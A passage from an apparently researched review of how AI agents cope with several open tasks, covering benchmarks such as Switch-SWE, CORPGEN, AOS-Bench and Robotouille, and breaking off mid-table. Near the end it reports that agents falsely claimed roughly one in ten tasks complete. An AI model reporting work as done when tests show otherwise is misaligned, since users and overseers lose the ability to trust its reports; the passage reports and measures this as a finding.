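During compaction, the add-on also instructs the model that writes the summary to preserve the requirements and pending work of suspended tasks. It does not change the files or the stored conversation, and its extra calls count towards the agent's normal time budget.

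Chang and colleagues tested selecting history alone, then together with the records. Each cell gives the completion rate in uninterrupted sessions, then the rate in switched ones.

| Version of OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.5% → 31.5% | 49.0% → 43.0% |
| Selected history | 45.5% → 42.5% | 49.5% → 46.5% |
| Selected history and task records | 46.0% → 47.0% | 49.5% → 48.5% |

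The loss fell from 15 points to −1 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 6 points to 1 for GLM-5.3. Selecting the history accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, though some of that may have come from the changed compaction. The add-on made almost no difference in uninterrupted sessions, so it does not seem to make the agent better at coding in general.

The agent still had five tasks open, followed the same schedule and did the same total work, yet the loss nearly disappeared, so much of the harm must have come from the shared context rather than from having several goals open. A goal limit would have been stricter than necessary for these sessions. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose completion rate in switched sessions rose by 15.5 points, about three standard errors. The rise of 5.5 points for GLM-5.3 could be chance. Nobody has shown that the add-on would do as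 much for the other five systems, which use other harnesses.

### More work or more open tasks?

The original loss is harder to interpret than the remedy, because the extra work in a switched session also gives the run more chances to break down. For example, the harness lets an agent continue after a timeout at most three times per session, and in a switched session that limit covers many more requests.

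To separate the effect of interleaving from that of length, a third group of agents would need to finish the four other tasks first and then do the scored task from beginning to end in the same conversation. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute. Its agents worked on an average of three bugs in a row in the same project. They fixed 36.5% of the bugs when each bug started a new conversation, and 36.9% when the conversation kept the full transcript of earlier work. A history of earlier tasks therefore did little harm when the agent stopped working on one bug before starting the next. This is consistent with interleaving being worse than length alone, but the chains were short and the bugs affected overlapping code, so useful information in the transcript may have offset some interference.

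Jin and colleagues also found that agents fixed far fewer bugs when building on their own earlier work, an effect that Switch-SWE excludes by using separate file copies. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the project already contained correct fixes for the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when it contained their own earlier work. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to its bug. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed. These agents worked on one bug at a time, so a limit on concurrent goals would not have prevented the damage.

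Chang and colleagues also used only one kind of schedule, always with four other tasks. Someone choosing a limit would need to know whether two open tasks do less harm than five, and their results can't show this. No task had to wait for a build or a user's approval, so the benchmark measures the possible benefits of a limit but not its drawbacks. They chose the tasks partly based on the results of earlier runs. If this favoured tasks on which interruptions had already caused trouble, the reported average loss would be too high.

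### Do language models forget as people do?

In the goal-activation model of human memory, a suspended goal can be hard to recover because it has decayed, other goals compete with it or nothing brings it back to mind. Language models have little trouble with decay as long as the text remains in the context. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People repeated an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated 20 without a mistake. The models were close to perfect on the other tasks too.

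Compaction can cause something like forgetting, but it happens suddenly, and the agent keeps only what the summary includes. When Wang and colleagues made models answer from at most four short notes, the models' scores became more like people's, but the models did not always forget the same things people did. A harness that summarises a suspended task may therefore lose details that a person would have remembered.

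#### Interference from older text

Competition between memories has a much closer parallel in models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested proactive interference, in which older information disrupts recall of newer information. They gave models a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Pollock", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest entry in each of 46 categories. Each category had between 3 and 400 updates. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled, and most wrong answers were entries that a later update had replaced. In similar experiments, people's accuracy also falls at first but then levels off.

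More updates also make the text longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories and less than 5% accurate with all 46. Larger models generally resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not. A longer window therefore gives an agent room for more unfinished tasks without making it better at keeping them apart.

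Instructions to forget earlier updates raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per category, and many of the remaining errors were entries from just before the instruction. A fake task boundary worked better. Wang and Sun inserted a made-up question and answer partway through, as if the model had already reported the latest entries, and then presented the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then handled 150 updates as well as it had previously handled 30 to 45. Completing one task before starting another creates a real boundary, which may help explain why the old transcripts in ChainSWE did so little harm.

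These tests ended in May 2025, and models differ widely. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest entry in each category. With three entries per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 25% for the first entry and 3% for the latest. Every model resisted interference better when recalling the first entry, whereas people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with old information than with new. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both, but OpenAI's o1 had the best overall score for first entries and ranked 35th for the latest ones.

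This kind of vulnerability could make an agent follow a requirement that the user has since replaced. It does not explain the failure in Click, where the agent implemented the later request and neglected the earlier one. Unlike the updates in these experiments, the later request in Click did not replace the earlier one. Word lists help isolate interference, but they do not capture every kind of mistake an agent can make.

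Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked for the source of such errors inside 15 models. The models read a series of letters and judged whether each matched the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Some letters instead matched one at a neighbouring position. When the distance was two places, the models wrongly accepted about 79% of these near misses. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity correctly identified 95% of the same errors as near misses, so the information was present but the models did not use it properly.

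Gong then found that making the models' attention more concentrated barely improved their performance, while partly erasing the identity of the irrelevant letters improved it substantially in nearly every case. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the task was artificial, but the result suggests why hiding irrelevant history might work better than telling an agent to concentrate.

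Even a brief change of task can lower a model's score. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) gave four models up to five solved examples before a question. After five text examples, GPT-4.1 mini scored 35% lower on questions about images than it did after examples of the same task. When the switch was from images to text, the drop was only 4.5%. Part of these drops may come from lost help rather than interference, because examples of the right task show the model how to answer.

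#### Missing reminders

A person who returns to a half-finished task needs a cue, and so does an agent if its context no longer contains the earlier work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent partway through a repair and gave its files to a second agent. Some second agents received only the files and the original request, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes based on it. The study covered 181 handoffs and three models for the second agent.

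The log or notes reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%, and the tokens by 42% to 63%. Completion rates rose by 1 to 15 percentage points, but the gains from notes were statistically significant for only one of the three models. An agent with only the files could often work out what its predecessor had been doing, but it needed considerably more actions and tokens to do so. The extra work was greatest when the first agent had already seen a test fail and begun to respond, because the files did not show what had failed or why the code had changed.

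The second agent is in the same position as one that returns after a context reset with no notes. By contrast, the agents in Switch-SWE usually had too much history, unless compaction had removed some of it. That may be why removing other tasks' history helped more there than adding records did. A harness with a long shared conversation therefore needs to filter it, while one that starts afresh needs to leave good notes.

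### When the user interrupts

Limiting an agent to one goal does not help when the user changes that goal. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested such changes with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks. Typically about 60% of the way through a task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew part of the request. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models tested, completed about 23%.

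In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey would start at Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. An agent can make this kind of error even when it has only one goal and the conversation is short.

Agents in this benchmark often used the new information in an update, judging by a comparison with runs that never received it. With up to three updates, each supplying something the task required, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% to 42%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three updates than with two, which Zou and colleagues attribute to interference, but the difference is a single task. Because the comparison runs never received the update, they don't measure how much better the agents would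 have done with the full request from the start.

A quick question can also make an agent abandon what it was doing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted five commercial voice agents while they were reading out a five-item report. The user either asked the agent to pause and came back later, or asked a follow-up question. The agents had instructions to resume the report in both cases.

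| Voice agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% |
| Average | 74% | 49% |

Every agent answered the question, but on average they returned to the report only about half the time. He et al. suggest that a pause signals more clearly that the agent should continue, whereas a question gives it something else to accomplish. The user's return after a pause is also a reminder, and nothing comparable happens after a question. Each agent's rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 cases per condition, but the rates fell for all five agents.

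In this respect, the voice agents faced a harder test than the coding agents in Switch-SWE, because they had to return to unfinished jobs by themselves, as an unattended agent would. The coding agents received a new request every time they were supposed to return. When the user gave the voice agents another job while five were already running, the share of cases in which they delivered all the results they were supposed to deliver fell from 80% to 59%. If each result had the same independent chance of arriving, one more job would have lowered the rate only to about 77%. The agents usually reported the new result, so most of the additional failures involved jobs the user had requested earlier.

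## Office agents given dozens of tasks in one session

In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft gave office agents up to 46 tasks in a single session, whereas the voice agents had at most six jobs running at once. The share of tasks the office agents completed fell as the number of tasks rose. The researchers also built a system to prevent this decline. It selects one task per work cycle and drops tasks that keep failing, so it partially limits goals. But the experiment varied how many tasks the agents received, not how many they had under way at once.

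### Why more tasks might cause more failures

The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Agents normally get one task at a time. Jaye and colleagues combined about 12, 23 or 35 of its office tasks, or all 46, into one prompt. The tasks involved Excel, Word, PowerPoint or several programs together, and every session had a six-hour limit.

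There are four proposed reasons why agents should fail more often with more tasks. The context fills up because it must hold the state of every unfinished task. Tasks interfere, so an agent with both a sales report and an engineering report to write may update the wrong spreadsheet. Tasks also depend on one another, so the agent has to find a workable order and remember what is blocked. Finally, choosing what to do next takes effort if the agent compares all its tasks before each action.

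A goal limit would reduce the effort of choosing what to do next, because the agent would choose only after finishing a task. But it could make dependencies between tasks harder to handle. In one of the paper's examples, a report needs an analysis, the analysis needs data from a colleague, and the request for data may need a draft of the report to make clear what is required. An agent allowed only one unfinished task at a time could never complete that report.

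### One task per cycle, with permission to give up

CORPGEN sets objectives for the month, turns them into 6 to 12 tasks for the day, and chooses its actions within each work cycle. In a cycle, the agent retrieves its plan and relevant memories, selects a task, works on it and stores a summary. It then updates the priorities in its queue.

Separate sub-agents do web research and operate the screen. Each has its own context and returns only a structured result, so the intermediate steps never enter the main agent's context. Memory has three tiers: working memory, which the system clears after every cycle; stored plans and summaries; and a larger archive that it searches by similarity. When the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, the system compresses routine observations but keeps errors and changes to tasks word for word.

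The agent skips a task after three failed attempts, each with up to 30 rounds of work. Without this rule, an agent limited to one task at a time would spend the rest of the session on an impossible task. The agent still abandons the tasks it skips, but the system records them as failures, so a user could see what remains to be done. Jaye and colleagues consider this rule critical, although they did not test the system without it.

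The limit is only partial because the agent can leave a task unfinished at the end of one cycle and choose another in the next. It can set aside any number of tasks this way.

### Percentages of very few tasks

The table converts the paper's completion percentages into numbers of tasks. The half-tasks presumably come from partial credit or from averaging two runs. UFO2 and computer-use-preview are agents that operate a computer, and the hierarchical version adds a layer of structure to computer-use-preview. CORPGEN used each of them in turn as its screen-operating sub-agent.

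| System | Completed of 12 | Of 23 | Of 35 | Of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Computer-use-preview | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hierarchical version | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| CORPGEN with UFO2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CORPGEN with computer-use-preview | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| CORPGEN with hierarchical version | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In the headline result, computer-use-preview's success rate fell from 16.7% (2 of 12 tasks) to 8.7% (4 of 46). If load made no difference, chance alone would put at least two of the six successes in the 12-task session about 36% of the time. UFO2's rate fell from 8.3% (1 of 12) to 4.3% (2 of 46), and chance would produce a fall at least that large about half the time.

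All three agents without CORPGEN completed a smaller share of the largest set of tasks than of the smallest. This slightly strengthens the evidence, but two of the agents use the same underlying model, and all three attempted the same tasks. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, a summary for a general audience, reports a fall from 16.7% to 8.7% "across all systems", although only one system had those rates.

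Even if the fall is real, the four proposed reasons may explain little of it. Six hours allows 30 minutes per task with 12 tasks but less than 8 minutes with 46, so agents could have completed a smaller share because they ran out of time. There was also no session with a single task. Every system failed at least three quarters of its tasks even at the lowest load, so many of the tasks may have been too hard for these agents in any setting.

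The researchers also did not report how many tasks each agent had started but not finished. An agent that received 46 tasks and did them one after another would never have had more than one under way. By contrast, the coding agents in Switch-SWE had to alternate between tasks, and their results could be compared with uninterrupted runs of the same task.

### The gain from earlier successes

Jaye and colleagues also added CORPGEN's parts to UFO2 one at a time, this time with separate sessions for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and tasks that needed several programs.

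| Version | Completed of 46 |
|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 2 |
| With planning and context management | 4 |
| With tools for explicit planning and reflection | 4 |
| With demonstrations of earlier successes | 7 |

The largest gain came from demonstrations. When a task succeeds, the system saves a short record of the actions that worked and shows it to the agent when a similar task comes up in the same program. This would also help an agent with only one task, so it does not specifically address the problem of having many.

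The paper bases its claim of a 3.5-fold improvement on the rise from 2 completed tasks to 7. With all the tasks in one session, the rise is from 2 to 4. In another test, with separate sessions for each program, UFO2 alone completed 5 tasks instead of 2. That gain of 3 tasks is as large as the gain from demonstrations, so the experiment is weak evidence about which part of CORPGEN matters most.

### Hundreds of instructions in one prompt

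Tests with far more data have measured how well models follow many instructions in a single prompt. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, then uses a program to check for each word. The table shows the percentage of words included by four of the 20 models tested.

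| Model | 10 words | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

The strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined roughly linearly, and weaker models dropped early before levelling off. As the number of required words rose, models mostly left words out rather than using the wrong form. Some of the decline comes from the length of the report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a required one.

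These thresholds are out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun in which newer models included all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000, though its score dipped once, at 4,000. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, but its reruns of three of the original models produced curves like those in the 2025 paper.

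Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 36 kinds of requirement, including exact word counts and sentences of steadily increasing length. As more requirements were added, performance fell most on those the model had to track throughout its answer. It fell little on including a given word, which the model only has to do once. When given seven requirements, GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met all of them less than half the time.

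### Multiplication or interference?

GPT-5.5's two results also differ because they use different measures. Arize counted the share of instructions followed, whereas Vasileva's threshold requires the model to follow every one. If failures are independent, a model that meets each of n requirements with probability p meets all of them with probability pⁿ, just as an agent would with n tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98.4% at 100 words would then imply that only about 20% of its reports included all 100.

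All-or-nothing scores can make a model look overloaded when it isn't. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity* that by 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in less than 2% of its answers (0.95^80 ≈ 0.017).

Experimenters can test whether requirements interfere with each other by multiplying the success rates for each one alone and comparing the product with the success rate for all of them together. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o met a character count 81% of the time, a sentence count 73% of the time and a paragraph count 87% of the time. Without interference, it should meet all three about 51% of the time, so a much lower rate would mean that the requirements interfere.

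*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) made this comparison for 231 pairs of instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. About 12% of the rest failed significantly more often than the product predicted, though this figure is rough because the paper's 95% interval (4.6% to 11.6%) excludes it. In one such pair, the model never produced both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, although an answer could contain both. Instructions therefore do interfere with each other, but the interference was concentrated in particular pairs, often involving the format of the answer.

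Vasileva instead checked whether requirements failed together within the same answer, and found that their failures were nearly independent. She concludes that the chance of meeting every requirement collapses because the individual success rates multiply, not because pairs of requirements interfere. However, the average success rate per requirement also fell, from about 72% with one requirement to 41% with eight. Multiplication cannot explain this drop, because it leaves the individual rates unchanged. Independent failures show that few pairs clash, but a model may still handle every requirement worse when it has more of them.

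For some models, part of that fall is due to the output token limit. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384.

Calculating from average success rates can also underestimate how often models meet every requirement. Raising 41% to the eighth power predicts complete success in less than 0.1% of answers, but the actual rate was 5.7%. Suppose one model meets each requirement 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average of 50% predicts complete success on eight requirements in 0.4% of answers. But the better model succeeds completely in 43% of its answers and the other almost never does, so the true average is about 21%. The calculation has to use separate rates for each model and requirement. Refusals complicate it further, because they make all the requirements in an answer fail together.

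The simplest check for an agent is whether the share of tasks it completes falls as the number of tasks grows. CORPGEN's completion rates are shares of this kind, so multiplying the success probabilities of individual tasks cannot explain their decline, though the shared time limit can.

Vasileva's results on repeated attempts also give some support to CORPGEN's rule of giving up. Five tries helped only about two fifths as much as five independent tries would have, because models tended to repeat the same failure.

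### Several problems, answered one by one

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested load with complete problems, which are closer to an agent's goals than words in a report are. They combined 3 to 12 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or 2 to 5 from AIME 2024, a difficult competition, in one prompt. They rotated the order so that every question appeared equally often in each position. The scores below are the percentages of individual questions answered correctly.

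| Model | GSM8K, alone → together | AIME 2024, alone → together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 81.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.1 | 73.3 → 49.7 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 → 93.9 | 79.2 → 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 89.2 → 91.3 | 76.7 → 26.6 |

Load barely affected performance on easy questions but greatly reduced it on hard ones. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overthinking, or unnecessarily long reasoning. Consistent with this, models trained to reason briefly lost less. On another set of mathematics problems, one small model with this training fell from 84% to 72%, while a similar model without it fell from 83% to 42%. Lack of output space cannot be the whole explanation, because raising the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may perform better under load, as they do on IFScale.

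The REST prompt told the models to answer the questions "one by one", so they lost accuracy even when instructed to work in the order that a goal limit would impose. The coding agents in ChainSWE also worked on their bugs one at a time, yet a full transcript of earlier work did them little harm. One difference is that they received each bug only after they had finished with the previous one, whereas the REST models saw every question at the start and had to answer them all in a single response.

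If that difference matters, a harness would do better to withhold queued goals than to list them all and tell the agent to take them in order. An experiment could test this with CORPGEN's tasks by giving one group of agents all 46 at the start and another group one at a time, with the same six hours in total.

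## Agents serving a stream of tasks

The office agents in *CORPGEN* received all their tasks at the start. AOS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), releases tasks while the agent is working. One of its experiments tests a goal limit directly by capping the number of open tasks at one or two. The cap of one did much worse than the alternatives, mainly because the agent never got to most tasks.

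### One machine and a queue of requests

Each run uses one machine with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. In a medium load, 10 tasks arrive over the first 20 minutes of a run that can last up to 150 minutes. In a heavy load, 20 tasks, half of them more demanding, arrive over an hour of a run that can last up to 240 minutes. The tasks, which include building software and training a text classifier, come mostly from existing tests of command-line agents.

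The agent can ask a dispatcher program which tasks have arrived, but it can't see later tasks or the schedule. It *claims* a task by marking it as taken. It can then do the work itself or start another agent, called a subagent, to do it. Claiming a task is close to starting a goal, although an agent could claim a task and never work on it. When the run ends, tests check the final files for every task, claimed or not, and some tests give partial credit. The success rate is the average credit per task.

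For comparison, each system also did every task separately, with the whole machine to itself. The two settings differ in more than concurrency. In the stream, tasks also share files and a time limit and compete for memory, and the agent is told to complete as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible.

### Lower success, faster delivery

All five systems had a lower success rate in the stream than alone, by 1.8 to 25.1 percentage points on medium loads and 13.0 to 22.7 on heavy ones. Relative speed in the table compares the credit a system earned per minute in the stream with what it earned per minute doing the same tasks one after another.

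| System | Medium: alone → stream | Relative speed | Heavy: alone → stream | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.5% → 79.7% | 2.06 | 75.5% → 62.5% | 1.85 |
| Kimi-K3, Kimi Code | 74.3% → 68.1% | 2.22 | 65.3% → 46.0% | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 85.3% → 70.9% | 1.68 | 71.0% → 52.9% | 1.04 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 74.9% → 53.9% | 1.73 | 60.1% → 44.4% | 2.46 |
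| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 79.5% → 54.4% | 1.49 | 58.1% → 35.4% | 1.57 |

On medium loads, Claude Opus 5 earned 98% of its usual credit in 48% of the time, so it worked about twice as fast. Running out of time inflates a system's relative speed if it never reaches its slowest tasks, because the hours those tasks would have taken are not counted. This is partly why GLM-5.3 has the highest relative speed on heavy loads. It took an average of 12 hours to do all 20 tasks in turn, but its stream runs ended after at most four hours.

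The medium-load losses of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 could be due to chance. The heavy-load losses are all statistically significant, but they come from only five sets of tasks. A flaw in the tests also exaggerates the medium-load losses. Five of the ten medium loads contain two tasks that must write different answers to the same file, `result.txt`, and the tests check it only at the end, so at most one of the two can pass. This lowered every system's medium-load score by at least 3.9 points, more than Claude Opus 5's entire loss at that load.

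On medium loads, success on isolated tasks was a poor guide to how well a system handled a stream of them. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 were 0.6 points apart on isolated tasks and 14 points apart in the stream. On heavy loads, the five systems ranked in the same order in both settings. Most of the loss on heavy loads came from tasks that a system never claimed, had not finished when time ran out, or completed after using too much memory. Poor work on tasks completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of any system's loss. On medium loads, however, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss came from tasks it had completed.

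The systems that claimed more tasks also left more of them open. On heavy loads, Claude Opus 5 claimed every task but never reported 19% of them as done. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left only 8% open, but it never claimed 48%. The other three systems fell in between on both measures, in the same order. An evaluation that counted only claimed tasks left open would rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro first, although it completed the fewest tasks.

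### Caps of one and two

Zhu and colleagues tested explicit caps by running GLM-5.3 under four policies. In two, a separate program handed out tasks in order of arrival and allowed either one or two open at once. In the other two, the agent decided for itself, with or without written guidance on managing resources and taking on tasks.

| Policy | Success, medium | Success, heavy | Tasks claimed, medium | Tasks claimed, heavy |
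|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one | 39.5% | 28.6% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Cap of two | about 56.6% | about 42.8% | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Agent decides, with guidance | 60.2% | 39.2% | 81.2% | 86.1% |

These figures exclude tasks with faulty tests. The agent with a cap of one never started 73% of all the tasks in the heavy loads.

Some of this neglect was unavoidable. The 20 tasks would take 12 hours if done one at a time, so an agent working that way can do about a third of them in four hours, and GLM-5.3 claimed about that many. But median processor use stayed below 30% under every policy while tasks waited, so the cap of one left the machine underused, much as it would leave a coding agent idle during builds.

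Raising the cap from one task to two added about 17 points on medium loads and 14 on heavy ones. Letting the agent decide how many tasks to hold made no further clear difference. It scored 2.7 points below the cap of two on medium loads and 1.6 above it on heavy ones, both well within the margin of error. On heavy loads, the agent held nearly four tasks at once when it decided for itself, but it used only slightly more processing power than with a cap of two (27.2% of capacity, against 26.7%). Zhu and colleagues did not test caps of three or more.

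Raising the time limit from four hours to 10 closed only 26% of the gap in success rate between a cap of one and letting the agent choose, which puts the success rate with the cap at about 33%. At GLM-5.3's usual pace, 10 hours would be enough for 16 or 17 of the 20 tasks, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Slow or stuck tasks may have held up the rest of the queue. A rule for giving up on such tasks, like the one in *CORPGEN*, would help to prevent this.

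### Success per task claimed

A cap could still be useful if it made the agent more likely to complete the tasks it did start. Zhu and colleagues do not report a success rate per claimed task, but dividing each policy's success rate by the share of tasks it claimed gives a rough estimate, shown in the table.

| Policy | Credit per task claimed, medium | Credit per task claimed, heavy |
|---|---|---|
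| Cap of one | 76% | 95% |
| Cap of two | 71% | 80% |
| Agent decides | 71% | 58% |
| Agent decides, with guidance | 74% | 46% |

The policies hardly differ on medium loads. On heavy loads, the 95% for the cap of one is too high to take literally, since GLM-5.3 got only 60% on the same loads when it did every task alone.

The policies reached different tasks. With a cap of one, the agent mostly saw the early arrivals, which may have been easier. Some credit probably also came from tasks that the agent never claimed. Heavy loads repeat some tasks, and because all tasks share files, the output of one copy can satisfy the tests for another. Under the cap of one, the agent completed 18.6% of the tasks with full marks, yet the success rate was 28.6%. For claimed tasks to account for the other 10 points, the remaining ones would have needed almost full marks too.

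The memory rule also favours low caps. If a run ever used more than 8 GB, every task the agent completed after that point scored zero. The machine did not enforce this limit, so the agent had still done the work.

A different calculation avoids most of these problems. It multiplies the share of tasks that the agent reported as complete by the share of those reports that the tests confirmed, then divides by the share of tasks it claimed. This excludes credit for unclaimed tasks and, apparently, the memory penalty. On heavy loads, the result is about 63% for a cap of one, 64% for a cap of two, 62% when the agent decided and 57% with guidance. The figure for a cap of two is the roughest, because the completion share available for it includes tasks with faulty tests. By this measure, a low cap did little or nothing to make a started task more likely to succeed.

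Memory is still a constraint, because exceeding the limit might have crashed some tasks on a machine that enforced it. But capping the number of open tasks is a crude way to control memory use. Across the five systems, half of the 12 heavy-load runs that exceeded the limit involved the same load, which included a task that needed about 5 GB by itself. A harness could allow many small tasks at once and run a large one alone.

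When Zhu and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 all 20 heavy tasks at the start instead of gradually, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 29.9%, and the number of runs that exceeded the memory limit rose from 2 of 15 to 7 of 15. This supports withholding queued goals from an agent, although the harm seems to have come from starting too many tasks together rather than from reading about them.

### Waiting and contention, not confusion

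Under both caps, each task had its own solver session, so no agent had another task's history in its context. The cap of two in effect limited how many separate agents could run at once. The experiment therefore measures waiting and competition for the machine, and provides little evidence on whether fewer open goals would reduce confusion in a shared conversation. Switch-SWE measured that confusion but excluded waiting.

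When the agent decided for itself, it coordinated everything from a main session. It could start subagents, but the median run in the benchmark used none. The cap of two therefore differed from the agent's own choice in how many tasks were open, who chose them and how much context they shared. The two setups may have scored similarly because holding more tasks helped but mixing them hurt about as much.

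False reports of completion were somewhat rarer under a cap of two. The tests confirmed 88% of the tasks reported as complete on medium loads and 87% on heavy ones, compared with 86% and 79% when the agent decided. With a cap of one, they confirmed 91% and 80%. Even under the best policy, roughly one in ten reports of completion was false.

Every task in AOS-Bench also has the same value, and none has a deadline or depends on another. The dispatcher releases tasks in the order they arrive, so the agent can't choose a short or urgent one from the queue. In ordinary use, a cap of one could do more harm than it did here, for example if an urgent bug fix arrived just after the agent had started a three-hour job.

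### Agents that slip into working one at a time

Some agents worked on only a few tasks at a time even though nobody had set a cap. Zhu and colleagues ran each system three times on the same load of 30 tasks, with a six-hour limit. Kimi-K3 reported completing 30, 6 and 30 tasks, despite identical inputs. In the second run, it worked on one task at a time.

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also never held more than one task at a time. GLM-5.3 completed only 11 of its 90 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 5. GPT-5.6 Sol never held more than two but completed 74, while Claude Opus 5 claimed all 90 and completed 88. Speed probably explains why GPT-5.6 Sol completed so many despite its narrow focus. On the 20-task loads, it needed about four hours to do all the tasks one after another, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 10 hours and GLM-5.3 needed 12.

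GLM-5.3 was also inconsistent on those 20-task loads. In 9 of its 15 runs it claimed every task and earned 51% of the available credit. In the other six it claimed between 5 and 10 tasks, held one or two at a time, and earned 35%. Its transcripts in these six runs were several times as long as Claude Opus 5's, but it worked mostly on the few tasks it had claimed and seldom checked for new ones. The cause is unknown. In two of the six runs, the harness had compacted the context, which might have made the agent lose track of the queue. Difficult early tasks could also have both kept the agent busy and lowered its score.

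### Cooking with delays

An agent benefits from a second open goal only if it uses the time it would otherwise spend waiting on the first. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong et al., 2025) tests this in a simulated kitchen. In one set of 10 recipes, any ingredients that need cooking come precooked, so the agent only has to cut and assemble. In another set, frying, boiling and filling a pot take several steps, and the agent can do something else in the meantime. For example, an agent making a burger saves time by putting the patty on the stove before it cuts the lettuce.

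The best agent, GPT-4o, completed 47% of the attempts without delays and 11% of those with them. It used ReAct, a method in which the model reasons briefly, takes one action, sees the result and repeats. Only one of its 11 successes with delays took the minimum number of steps, compared with 26 of the 47 without them. Some of the wasted steps came from waiting while food cooked. The agent succeeded 16% of the time when it started the slow steps first and 6% when it didn't, partly because a run failed once it exceeded 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

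More than half of the failures on recipes with delays came from breaking the rule that each station, such as a stove or cutting board, can hold only one item, rather than from poor use of waiting time. These recipes are also longer and use more kinds of station, so the drop from 47% to 11% overstates the effect of the delays.

Later agents do considerably better. *MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 with ReAct reached 63.6% without delays and 24.7% with them. The paper's own system, in which a conventional planning program chooses the actions and a language model only translates, reached 71.2% and 41.3%. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the step limits vary. *ReCAP* (2025), for example, allowed four times the minimum number of steps.

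ReCAP resembles a goal limit inside a single task. It divides a recipe into subtasks, works through the first and then returns to the rest of the plan. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) argue in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* that this makes the agent wait idly. While the pot fills with water, the agent could be putting a bowl on the table, but it can't start that subtask until the first one ends. Their alternative, GiG, lets the agent start a new subtask whenever one becomes possible. The table shows success rates without and with delays.

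| Model | ReCAP | ReAct | GiG |
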